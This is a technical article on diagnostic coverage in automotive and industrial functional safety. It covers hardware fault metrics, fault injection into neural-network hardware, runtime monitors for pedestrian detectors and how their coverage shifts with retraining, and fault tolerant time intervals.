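The metric is usually higher than the coverage because it is calculated from the total fault rate, which includes faults that cannot violate the safety goal. Suppose the detector's computer has a total fault rate of 500 FIT, of which 200 FIT could directly prevent emergency braking. With 90% coverage, 20 FIT remain, and the metric is 1 − 20/500, or 96%, which is enough for level B but not for level C. With 99% coverage, 2 FIT remain, and the metric is 99.6%, which is enough for level D.

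A second metric covers *latent faults*, such as a broken backup sensor that nobody notices until the main sensor also fails. Its targets are lower, at 60% for level B and 80% for level C, according to Systems Synapse.

### How engineers arrive at a coverage figure

The quickest method is to look up the diagnostic technique in a table. IEC's 1999 draft gives the highest coverage that a designer may claim for each one:

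| Technique | Highest claim |
|---|---|
| Parity bit for each memory word | low |
| "Walk-path" memory test | medium |
| Error-correcting code for memory | high |
| Two copies of the memory, with comparison | high |
| Processor self-test with a few patterns | low |
| Majority vote between several processors | high, depending on the quality of the voting |
| Watchdog timer without a time window | low |

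A parity bit records whether a memory word contains an odd or even number of ones. One flipped bit changes the parity, but two flips cancel out, which helps explain why the technique is rated as providing only low diagnostic coverage. A watchdog timer raises an alarm if the program does not send a signal in time. Without a time window, it does not detect a program that signals too early because it has skipped some of its steps.

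A computer contains many parts with different diagnostics, which engineers combine using a *failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis* (FMEDA). Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU* describes FMEDA as a quantitative, bottom-up analysis of random hardware faults only. The analyst lists the parts with their failure rates, divides each rate among the part's failure modes, decides which modes are dangerous, and gives each dangerous mode a coverage value. The criticality number in MIL-STD-1629A does not include this coverage factor.

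For example, suppose the detector's computer has 60 FIT of dangerous failures in its memory with 99% coverage, 30 FIT in its processor with 90%, and 10 FIT in its clock with 60%. Diagnostics detect 59.4 + 27 + 6 = 92.4 FIT, so total coverage is 92.4%. The clock causes only a tenth of the dangerous failures but more than half of the undetected ones, so a better watchdog would help more than better memory protection.

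Coverage values taken from tables are assumptions about a typical design. Engineers can test the actual design by injecting faults, in simulation or on a real chip, and counting how many of the dangerous ones its diagnostics detect. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) notes that ISO 26262 requires extensive fault injection, but that trying every possible fault in a complex automotive chip would be impractical. It suggests that a program trained by reinforcement learning could pick each new fault based on how much the previous ones had improved coverage. This might reveal gaps quickly, but the faults would not be a random sample, so the share detected would be a poor estimate of coverage in the field.

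Harmless faults can also distort the result. Suppose engineers inject 10,000 random bit flips and the diagnostics report 9,900 of them, which looks like 99% coverage. If only 200 of the flips were dangerous and 50 of those went unreported, coverage is actually 150 out of 200, or 75%. The 3/n rule for tests without failures also applies here, so engineers need about 300 dangerous faults, all of them detected, to support a claim of 99% coverage with 95% confidence. If 2% of random flips are dangerous, that takes about 15,000 injections.

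### What coverage meant in 1969

The term is older than these standards. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider introduced it in *Reliability Modeling Techniques for Self-Repairing Computer Systems* (1969), which deals with computers that replace their own broken parts with spares. For them, coverage was a conditional probability:

c = P(the system recovers | a fault occurs)

To recover, the computer has to detect the fault, find the broken part, switch to the spare and continue with correct data. If any of these steps fails, the fault is not covered.

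Coverage matters because an unreliable switch limits how much spares can help. Suppose a computer has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, and so does its spare. If the switch to the spare always works, the system fails only when both computers fail, a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the switch works 90% of the time, the probability of system failure is 0.01 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 11 in 10,000. Adding more spares hardly helps, because in 10 out of 10,000 missions the computer fails and the switch to the first spare fails too.

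The diagnostic coverage ratio in IEC 61508 can leave out everything that happens after a fault is detected. If diagnostics detect 90% of dangerous failures and the reaction succeeds in 95% of those cases, coverage is 90% under IEC 61508 but 85.5% under the 1969 definition, which also counts whether the reaction succeeds. The IEC 61508 figure is still 90% if the reaction is a warning light that the driver overlooks.

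The definition in the first edition of IEC 61508 was closer to the old idea. Hauge and colleagues quote it as the fractional decrease in the probability of dangerous hardware failures that results from the diagnostic tests. Read literally, this definition counts only tests that reduce that probability, but the standard calculated coverage with the same ratio of rates. Hauge and colleagues therefore warn that the real effect depends on what happens after a fault is detected, particularly whether it triggers an automatic shutdown or only an alarm that an operator has to answer.

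Other rules in the standards partly cover the system's reaction to a detected fault. IEC's definition of a *diagnostic function* requires it to detect the fault and start a specified reaction, though a reaction that starts may not finish. Lundteigen explains that engineers calculating the safe failure fraction may count a detected dangerous failure only if it forces the system into a safe state, or if someone resolves it quickly compared with the time available to respond to a hazardous event. A designer who quotes 90% coverage should therefore also say what the system does after it detects those failures.

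### Bit flips and stuck circuits in a neural network's hardware

The chips and memory that run a neural network can fail like any other hardware, and the definition of diagnostic coverage applies to those faults unchanged. The effect of a fault depends heavily on how long it lasts. A bit flip in an intermediate result usually affects only one image, whereas a flip in a stored weight makes the network use the wrong value for every image until the weights are reloaded.

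*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) studies flips of the second kind in driver-assistance networks. It focuses on double flips, which occur in real memory chips and which standard error-correcting codes cannot repair. Its method searches for the most sensitive weight bits and the most critical moments of a drive. In simulation, the resulting faults caused unwanted acceleration, lane departures and collisions. Because the search looks for the worst cases, these results don't measure how often a random double flip would have such effects.

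Permanent defects are harder to recover from, since reloading the weights does not repair a circuit. *FLARE* (2026) deals with manufacturing defects that pass factory screening and later corrupt results without any error signal. Many AI chips calculate with a grid of small processing elements. Each multiplies an input by a stored weight and adds the product to a running sum for its column. Earlier tests sent the same value to every row, so they could detect a defect in a column but not locate its row. *FLARE* sends values without common factors. If one weight is wrong by e and its row receives the value x, the column's sum is wrong by e × x, so with suitable values of x, the size of the error identifies the row.

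*RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on a network that helps Belle II, a particle physics experiment, choose which collisions to record. Radiation from the collisions can flip bits in the chip that runs the network. In a simulation of the chip's 211,245 signals, the team injected 1,442,840 flips, each lasting until the chip next wrote to that signal. The simulated flips arrived every 1.8 microseconds on average, far more often than in reality, because testing every signal in a separate run would have taken about 488 days. The team counted a run as failed if processing stopped or took too long, or if the output had an unreadable format, but did not check whether readable output was correct.

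When the flips were spread over the whole design, only 0.02% of 5,908 runs ended without a failure, mostly because the injection rate was artificially high. Failure came after an average of 44 microseconds, or about 24 flips, so most flips did not stop the chip by themselves.

The measured time also depended heavily on where the monitors were. The 44 microseconds came from monitors between the processing stages. On the same runs, the chip's existing checks, a timer inside the network and a format check at the final output, gave an average of 110 microseconds. For flips in the first processing stage alone, the two figures were 30 and 142 microseconds, a difference of 78.7%. Monitoring only the end of the chain therefore made the hardware look more reliable than it was.

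The monitors between stages check for gaps in the data. Each stream normally delivers data every 125 nanoseconds, and a gap of more than 2 microseconds counts as a failure. A similar monitor in the car would flag a pedestrian detector that stopped producing output, but not one that sent an empty list of boxes on time.

Many bit flips have no effect on the output. The chip may overwrite the bit before using it, or its logic may ignore the wrong value. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which injected 100,000 faults per scenario into a neural-network accelerator for satellites, puts these cases in a separate "no effect" category.

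The network's arithmetic masks other flips. Many networks replace every negative intermediate result with zero, so a flip that turns −3 into −7 has no effect after the next step. Well-trained networks can also have redundancy, as *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) notes, so that one wrong value has little influence on the answer. If a flip lowers the confidence score for a pedestrian from 0.93 to 0.92, the detector still draws the box.

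The dangerous flips are mostly those that change a number by a large amount. In an 8-bit whole number, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 1 and flipping the highest changes it by 128. The range is far greater in the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10^38, which overwhelms everything else in the sum. Flips in the control logic can be just as serious, since they may stop the calculation or send correct results to the wrong place.

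The network running on a chip affects the chip's dangerous failure rate. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jonckers and colleagues, who injected faults while an accelerator ran three image-classification networks. Redundancy in the model and its training accuracy each changed the rate of critical faults by roughly a factor of ten. A coverage figure measured with one version of a pedestrian detector may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the chip and its diagnostics stay the same.

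### Where the two standards stand

Both standards are under revision. The entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the third edition of IEC 61508's hardware part as still in development, with voting closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition adds requirements on diagnostic functions and moves the material on semiconductors to a separate part. IEC's 2025 draft of the definitions part also introduced terms for diagnostic functions and for classes of AI technology.

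The next edition of ISO 26262 is further from completion. The comment period for a working draft of its vocabulary part closed on 3 March 2026, and the 2018 edition remains in force. *Automotive Standards Update*, from the consultancy Omnex, gives the second quarter of 2028 as the planned publication date and lists machine-learning validation and runtime assurance among the gaps that the committees still have to address.

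## Coverage when the failure is a wrong model output

Hardware diagnostics can't detect the error when a network misses a pedestrian without a hardware fault. A runtime monitor may flag some of these misses, and its developers will want to report the share it flags as a percentage, like the coverage of hardware diagnostics. Whether that percentage counts as diagnostic coverage can affect which integrity level they may claim for the system.

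### Three premises behind the hardware figure

The argument against using the term "diagnostic coverage" for model errors is that hardware coverage assumes failures that occur at random and at a known rate, a complete list of failure modes, and a diagnostic that works equally well in all environments. According to this argument, a neural network's wrong outputs meet none of these conditions, so a coverage figure for them is meaningless.

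A missed pedestrian is a systematic failure as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines the term, because the same image produces the same miss in every car. Model errors are not random in the way bit flips are, and no handbook lists the rate at which networks overlook people.

But diagnostic coverage is a ratio of two rates, so it requires only that those rates exist. The situations a detector meets in traffic vary by chance, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 does have a failure rate. That rate depends on both the network and its surroundings, and the same software would have a different one in a town with longer nights. The rate therefore exists, although the objection does show that it is hard to obtain and often doesn't carry over to other surroundings.

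Engineers usually calculate hardware coverage part by part from a list of failure modes, but nobody can list every way a detector might overlook someone. They can instead estimate coverage directly by collecting dangerous errors from representative traffic and measuring the fraction that set off the alarm. The sample then includes unnamed failure modes as often as they occur on the road.

A claim of 99% coverage needs a sample of 300 dangerous cases. At a rate of one miss per 10,000 encounters, collecting that many would take three million labelled encounters. Staging difficult scenes would produce misses faster, but not necessarily in the proportions found on the road.

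The team also has to decide what counts as a dangerous error, because the monitor's coverage depends on that definition. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier theory treated a monitored component's output as either a success or a failure. But a detector may find three of four pedestrians, and missing someone on the pavement is usually less serious than missing someone in front of the car. A usable definition might be "a pedestrian in the car's path and within 50 metres, missed in at least two of five consecutive images".

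The premise about surroundings is the best supported. Fog does not affect how an error-correcting code repairs a flipped bit, but it may make a monitor that examines camera images much less effective. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) reviewed monitors that watch a network's inputs, internal values or outputs. Input monitors work for obvious anomalies but work poorly for subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Output monitors are simple but can miss errors, because networks often give confident wrong answers in unfamiliar situations. They conclude that no single monitor can deal with all the risks.

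### Coverage as a conditional probability

The best reply to the argument is that one quantity remains well defined:

C = P(alarm | dangerous wrong output)

Coverage here is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm, given that the network has just made a dangerous error. It has a definite value once the team has fixed the network version, the definition of a dangerous error and the operating conditions, including how often each situation occurs. "Urban roads, day and night" describes both a city with 5% night driving and one with 40%, and the monitor's coverage may differ between them.

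The dependence on the mix is easy to calculate. If errors fall into several kinds, total coverage is the average of the coverage for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of all dangerous errors:

C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the errors caused by bad weather and 79% of the errors on unusual pedestrians, such as people in costume or pushing a wheelbarrow.

| Weather errors | Errors on unusual pedestrians | Coverage | Uncaught |
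|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| 20% | 80% | 83% | 17% |

The share of uncaught errors more than triples, even though the network and the monitor are unchanged. Moving the fleet from a foggy coast to a sunny city during carnival might cause such an increase. The weights are shares of the errors, not of the driving time, so if fog is present for 1% of the hours but causes half of the errors, its weight is one half.

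Coverage also depends on the network. Suppose an old version makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance, and the monitor catches 90. Retraining then removes 60 of the errors, 58 of which the monitor would have caught. The monitor catches 32 of the remaining 40, so coverage falls from 90% to 80%.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 100 | 40 |
| Caught | 90 | 32 |
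| Uncaught | 10 | 8 |
| Coverage | 90% | 80% |

The car is now safer because fewer errors get past the monitor, even though coverage has dropped by ten percentage points. A manager who compared only the coverage figures would reject the safer version. If an engineer assumed that coverage was still 90%, they would accept it but expect four uncaught errors when there are actually eight.

Retraining can also make the car more dangerous even when the network, judged by itself, looks much better. If retraining removed 62 errors that the monitor used to catch and introduced two new ones that the monitor misses, the network would again make only 40 errors, but 12 of them would go uncaught, two more than before.

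### A driving controller that outgrew its monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, produced this outcome in a simulator. They wanted to test a shortcut in safety arguments, which is to estimate the accident rate as

accident rate = rate of hazardous situations × (1 − coverage)

and to measure the two factors separately. The attraction is that this takes far less testing. To support a limit of one accident per 10 million kilometres directly, a team would need about 30 million kilometres without an accident. With the shortcut, 30,000 kilometres without a hazardous situation and 3,000 simulated hazards, all of them caught, lead to roughly the same limit. The team could also keep the coverage figure whenever it retrained the driving software, provided that coverage stays the same.

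A single neural network drove the simulated car using sensor data. The monitor was ordinary software without machine learning. It used LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light and which the neural network did not use. The monitor estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead from two consecutive LiDAR measurements and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close.

The team saved the controller at five stages of its training, C1 to C5, and tested each on the same 2,400 trips through a simulated city. The trips combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

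The team then replayed every trip with the monitor switched on. The car repeated its recorded actions, and the monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, which is about 28 metres at the car's top speed of 50 km/h. If the car had driven the route afresh, a false alarm early in the trip could have slowed it so that it never met the hazard. Coverage was the number of crashes prevented divided by the number that happened without the monitor. This measure counts an alarm only if the braking prevents the crash, which makes it similar to the 1969 definition of coverage.

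C2 and C5 were the two safest controllers without the monitor:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor (C2 → C5) | Coverage (C2 → C5) | Crashes per km with monitor (C2 → C5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

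At every level of traffic, C5 crashed less often than C2 without the monitor but more often with it. The contrast was greatest with twice as many vehicles, where C5 had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it. Terrosi and colleagues explain that extra training can remove hazards that the monitor would have handled anyway while adding some that it can't handle. C2 drove worse, but more of its mistakes were ones that emergency braking could correct.

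Applying the coverage measured with C2 to C5 gives a predicted average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels, which is 39% below the actual average of 0.174.

With 600 trips per level and at most one crash per trip, each coverage figure has a standard error of at least about two percentage points. The fall in coverage from 76% to 57% is far too large to be chance, but the rise from 0.120 to 0.125 crashes per kilometre in normal traffic could easily be. The evidence that the car became less safe comes mainly from the other three levels and from the fact that the crash rate rose at all four.

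More training did not always produce this effect either. C1, the least trained controller, crashed almost once per kilometre, and with the monitor it was worse than C5 at every level. C3 had more training than C2 and drove less safely even without the monitor.

Even C5 crashed about once every two to three kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues chose such an immature controller to get enough crashes to count, and they don't expect the numbers to carry over to real cars. They also left out crashes caused by the monitor itself, such as rear-end collisions after needless braking. False alarms occurred in 0.4 to 1% of the time steps in which the car was safe. At ten steps per second, that is one false alarm step every 10 to 25 seconds on average, though they may come in bursts.

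The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. Even so, anyone making a safety argument that relies on constant coverage now has to justify that assumption. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that a team has to assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller, which gives up much of the saving in tests.

### Shared blind spots

Terrosi and colleagues gave their monitor a separate sensor, as good practice recommends. Many monitors use the same camera as the network they check, or were trained on the same images, so both are likely to fail together.

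A monitor could be a second pedestrian detector that raises an alarm when it finds someone the main detector has not reported. If each detector missed 1% of pedestrians and their misses were independent, both would miss the same person in one encounter out of 10,000, and the monitor would catch 99% of the main detector's misses.

Now suppose that all the misses involve people in dark clothes standing in shadow, who make up 2% of pedestrians, and that each detector misses half of them. Each detector still misses 1% of all pedestrians, so testing each detector separately would give the same scores as before. But anyone the main detector misses is in this group, so the monitor has only a 50% chance of finding them. Both detectors miss the same person in one encounter out of 200, which is 50 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

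When two programs share a camera, they also share its blind spots, which training can't remove. If low sun saturates the image and hides a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from both programs' input. An image-quality check may still detect the glare, but not whether anyone is behind it.

A monitor can miss a detector's errors when both rely on the same training data. For example, if the training images include many people sitting on kerbs whom the annotators did not label as pedestrians, the detector learns to ignore such people. A monitor that checks whether the current image resembles the training data will work as intended but raise no alarm when the detector misses someone sitting on a kerb, because the training data contains many similar images.

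Using a different sensor and different software removes some of these common causes, but it doesn't make coverage constant. The LiDAR monitor in the crash experiment had both, and its coverage still fell by 14 to 19 percentage points between C2 and C5. Dark clothes have little effect on LiDAR, but no monitor that can only brake can help when a car pulls out too late for braking to work.

Published monitors are often designed to detect something other than wrong outputs. Of the 16 methods in the overview table by Schotschneider and colleagues, most detect unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attacks, and only one is listed as detecting missed objects. A monitor could flag 95% of unfamiliar images and still have much lower coverage of missed pedestrians if most of the misses occur in familiar scenes.

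### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Coverage leaves out the harm that a monitor does. A monitor that raised an alarm on every image would have 100% coverage, and the car would never move. Guérin and colleagues therefore use three measures that compare whole systems. Each output of the network receives a safety score S for what happens afterwards and a mission score M for how well the system continues to do its job. The measures are averages over the operating conditions:

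- safety gain = S(network with monitor) − S(network alone)
- residual hazard = S(perfect network) − S(network with monitor)
- availability cost = M(network alone) − M(network with monitor)

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is what remains. Together they equal the hazard of the network without a monitor. Availability cost is the useful work, such as driving, that the monitor prevents.

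If a wrong output without an alarm scores 0 for safety and every other outcome scores 1, coverage equals the monitor's safety gain (the increase in average safety score) divided by the share of outputs that are wrong. Coverage here means the share of errors that the monitor catches. This scoring treats all errors as equally dangerous and assumes that a false alarm can reduce availability but never safety.

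Guérin and colleagues tested how much the scoring matters by building an emergency braking system in the simulator that Terrosi and colleagues used. A pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and the car stops if the detector places a box in a critical area ahead. The monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if boxes appear or disappear implausibly from one image to the next. The team ran this scene 53 times with 12 kinds of image disturbance, such as smoke, rain and glare, and scored the runs in two ways.

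| What the team scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about 76% of the detection errors (0.187 out of 0.247) with few false alarms, but it prevented only half of the collisions and reduced driving time by 80%. Driving time fell this much mainly because a single false alarm, even on an early image, stopped the car for the rest of the run. A real car could drive on after a few seconds, which would make the reduction smaller. The collision figures are also based on few cases, because only eight runs, about 15%, would have ended in a collision without the monitor.

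A monitor can reduce safety. Guérin and colleagues tested one for a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. The monitor analyzes each possible landing zone more closely and rejects those that seem to contain a road or a building. If none remain, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard 0.195 when the team scored each zone separately, but the gain was only 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212 when it scored the place where the drone would actually land. By rejecting a safe zone, the monitor can force the drone to land in a worse place, so the safety gain is negative for some images. A car's monitor can similarly reduce safety by causing ghost braking, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

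The three measures still depend on the mix and the model. Guérin and colleagues stress that the measures are valid only for one network and one set of operating conditions, and that the test data must represent those conditions. The advantage of the measures is that the team must write down what it considers harmful before it calculates anything.

### What FAME's 93.5% measures

*Taming Silent Failures* introduces a monitoring framework called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment) and reports a high detection rate for silent failures. Engineers write a safety requirement as a formula in a logic for values that change over time, and a program turns the formula into a monitor. In the experiment, the requirement was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images.

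The test used one detector in a driving simulator. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. Another 100 scenarios had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and in 31 of them the detector failed the requirement without any error signal. The monitor caught 29 of these 31 failures (93.5%).

With only 31 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. A bigger problem than sampling error is that not all 31 cases are dangerous failures. In one, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian and the confidence score dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images, but the detector never lost the pedestrian. In another, glare made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 images in a row, which could well have led to a collision, yet each case counts as one violation.

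In the two cases that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The requirement covers only objects classified as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to check. It caught all 29 failures that the requirement covers, so the 93.5% is the share of test failures that fell under the requirement. If half of the failures on the road were confident mislabellings, the same monitor would catch about half of all failures.

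The paper calls this a gap in the specification and proposes a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labeled "statue". This is easy to check in a simulator, but a car in traffic has no ground-truth labels, so the rule works as a test requirement but not as a runtime check.

The paper reports no false alarms in 100 runs but calculates that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per run. At that rate, a driver who makes two trips a day would have a false alarm about every two weeks, if a run is comparable to a short trip. The paper doesn't give the number of false alarms in the 69 difficult scenarios without a violation, where one would expect more.

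The experiment in *Taming Silent Failures* shows that a simple monitor, using less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time, can flag unstable detections that would otherwise go unreported. It doesn't measure the share of dangerous errors the monitor catches in representative traffic, and because the alarm wasn't connected to the brakes, it doesn't show how many collisions the monitor would have prevented. The experiment therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that such a monitor provides the diagnostic coverage ISO 26262 requires.

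### The AI technology classes in the draft of IEC 61508

In 2024, ISO/IEC noted that the mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI and that some prohibited it outright. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 takes a more differentiated approach, using three classes from the same ISO/IEC document, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has also adopted unchanged under the same title:

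| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional safety standards |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction |
| III | Existing standards are not enough, and no adequate additional methods are known |

The class depends on the methods available for showing that something is safe, so it can change as research advances. One product can also contain components of different classes. The software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can belong to Class I, while the deep learning model more likely belongs to Class II or III. According to the document, a neural network's learned parameters are often too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify.

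It combines the classes with usage levels, which describe how much the AI influences safety. Level A1 is for AI that can make automatic decisions within a safety-related system, as the pedestrian detector does. Level A2 is for AI that cannot make such decisions, such as AI used for diagnostics. A monitor that is itself a neural network may therefore need its own classification, and the assessment can change if the system's safety depends heavily on the monitor.

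Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often a safety system has to act. The learned controller in the crash experiment fits Level C because a separate monitor handled emergency braking. But training changed the kinds of hazards the monitor faced as well as their number, so a team that tracked only how often the monitor had to act would have missed the fall in coverage.

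The scope in IEC's draft of the general requirements covers Class I software, and Class II software when the standard is used with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't cover Class III software, although a note allows engineers to assign a safety integrity level to the hardware that runs it. IEC's draft of the software part is less clear, because its scope lists Classes II and III beside Class I without mentioning this restriction. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is also unfinished. Its third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains application examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

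For a figure such as FAME's 93.5%, it matters whether a class applies to the monitor or to the detector. The monitor is a short program that evaluates a fixed formula, so engineers could probably develop it as Class I software. That would give good grounds for believing that it evaluates the formula correctly, but not for estimating how many of the detector's dangerous errors violate the formula, because that depends on the detector.

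If the detector belongs to Class II, a measured coverage could be part of the additional evidence. The team would have to state the network version, the operating conditions, the mix of errors and the definition of a dangerous error, and repeat the measurement after retraining. If the detector belongs to Class III, the draft provides no way to derive an integrity level for the software from a coverage figure, however high. The figure does not belong in the safe failure fraction in either case, because engineers calculate that fraction from random hardware failures.

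The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires AI to stop learning before the product goes into use, except at usage level D, where the AI has no effect on the safety function. This restriction is sensible for a monitored detector, because if the network kept learning on the road, its errors would keep changing and nobody would know the monitor's current coverage.

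## The time available: the fault tolerant time interval

A monitor with 100% coverage prevents no collisions if every alarm comes too late for the car to stop. The time limit is the *fault tolerant time interval* (FTTI). *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, which defines the FTTI as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The definition assumes that no safety mechanism acts, so the interval depends on the car, the traffic and the hazard, not on the monitor's speed.

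### Detection, reaction and the fault handling time interval

A safety mechanism needs time to detect a fault and time to react to it. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the ISO 26262 scheme to networked devices, marks four moments. The fault occurs at t₁, the system detects it at t₂, the reaction ends in a controlled state at t₃, and the FTTI runs out at t₄.

| Interval | From | To |
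|---|---|---|
| Fault detection time interval (FDTI) | t₁ | t₂ |
| Fault reaction time interval (FRTI) | t₂ | t₃ |
| Fault handling time interval (FHTI) | t₁ | t₃ |
| Fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) | t₁ | t₄ |

The reaction has to end before the FTTI does:

FHTI = FDTI + FRTI < FTTI

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) states the rule in this form and includes fault "qualification", the time a mechanism takes to confirm that a fault is real, in the detection time. A monitor that waits for several suspicious images before raising an alarm spends most of its detection time on qualification.

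Not every source uses the terms like this. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023), which applies the intervals to attacks on a car's network, measures the FHTI from the start of the attack until the car reaches a safe state. It describes the FHTI as only "ideally" the sum of detection and reaction time, because sending and processing messages takes extra time. This matches the definition above if engineers include those delays in either the detection or the reaction time. If they add only the data-sheet values for the monitor and the brake, they leave out the network delay and underestimate the FHTI.

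*Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023), a paper on processors for space, departs further from the standard. It describes the FTTI as the sum of the times for detection, response and return to a safe state, and presents faster recovery as a way to reduce the FTTI. Under the 2018 definition, faster recovery shortens the FHTI but does not change the FTTI. If the deadline were the sum of the system's own delays, every system would meet it, however slow.

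### Process safety time in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has a similar limit, the *process safety time*. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, describes it as the time between a failure in the equipment or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* uses almost the same wording. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a definition from the standard in which the interval ends earlier, when the protective action must be complete to prevent the event. The two end points are nearly the same for a valve that closes in milliseconds, but far apart for a car that needs seconds to stop.

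Analog Devices gives the example of a robot without a cage. Machine safety standards generally assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. If a scanner detects someone 2 m from a stationary robot's reach, the arm has to stop within 1.25 s.

The standard requires the interval between diagnostic tests, plus the time to reach a safe state, to be shorter than the process safety time. It uses the whole test interval because a fault may occur just after a test. The safety manual for a family of control chips from Texas Instruments (2023) similarly defines detection time as the longest time that a safety mechanism takes to detect a fault. Suppose the pedestrian detector's computer checks its stored weights once per second, and the car needs another 0.4 s to process the alarm and build up brake pressure. The design must then allow for 1.4 s, although on average the check would detect a fault half a second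 sooner.

Brown explains that the rule applies to safety functions that act often or continuously and have only a single channel, without redundancy. With two channels, the second can bring the equipment to a safe state even if a fault in the first goes undetected. For machinery with redundant channels, Analog Devices cites European recommendations for testing as infrequently as once a year at safety integrity level 2 and once a month at level 3.

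Alternatively, for functions that have to act more than once a year, the diagnostics may be slower than the process safety time if they run at least 100 times as often as the function has to act. If a car needs emergency braking once in 100 hours of driving, an hourly test is enough. A bit flips at a random moment, unrelated to the traffic, so the chance that an emergency falls between the flip and the next test is at most about 1%.

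That reasoning does not hold for a model error. A detector that does not recognise people in wheelchairs fails when a person in a wheelchair is in front of the car, so the failure and the emergency always happen together. A monitor for such errors therefore has to meet the deadline without any extra time between the failure and the emergency.

### Judging when the hazardous event begins

HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024) describes ISO 26262 as a framework that specifies what engineers have to do, but not necessarily how. For example, the standard calls for engineers to identify the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) and divide it appropriately, but offers very little guidance on doing so, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman, 2019). That paper also ends the interval at the violation of a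 safety goal rather than at the hazardous event. If the goal is "the car brakes whenever a collision is imminent", the car violates it some time before any collision.

In a related criticism, Jones and colleagues (2024) point out that engineers can record the time of a fault exactly, especially if they inject it themselves, but currently use subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, one engineer might choose the moment of impact, another the last moment the car could have stopped, and a third the moment the pedestrian has to jump aside. This choice can change the FTTI by seconds.

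An earlier proposal, for trucks, uses a distance instead of a moment. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Awowede and colleagues, 2021) defines a *risk threshold* as the distance that a malfunction may acceptably make the vehicle travel. Engineers pick a malfunction and its hazard, design a vehicle experiment that simulates the hazard, agree on the threshold and calculate the FTTI from the equations of motion. The paper applies this method to unintended acceleration, unintended motion, motion in the wrong direction and increased stopping distance.

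Suppose a fault makes a stationary truck accelerate at 1 m/s², and everyone agrees that it may roll 0.5 m. The time follows from the distance s and the acceleration a:

t = √(2s / a) = √(2 × 0.5 / 1) = 1.0 s

If the truck's manufacturer prefers a threshold of 0.25 m, the FTTI falls to 0.7 s. The threshold is still a judgement, but it is a measurable distance, so both companies can see what they disagree about.

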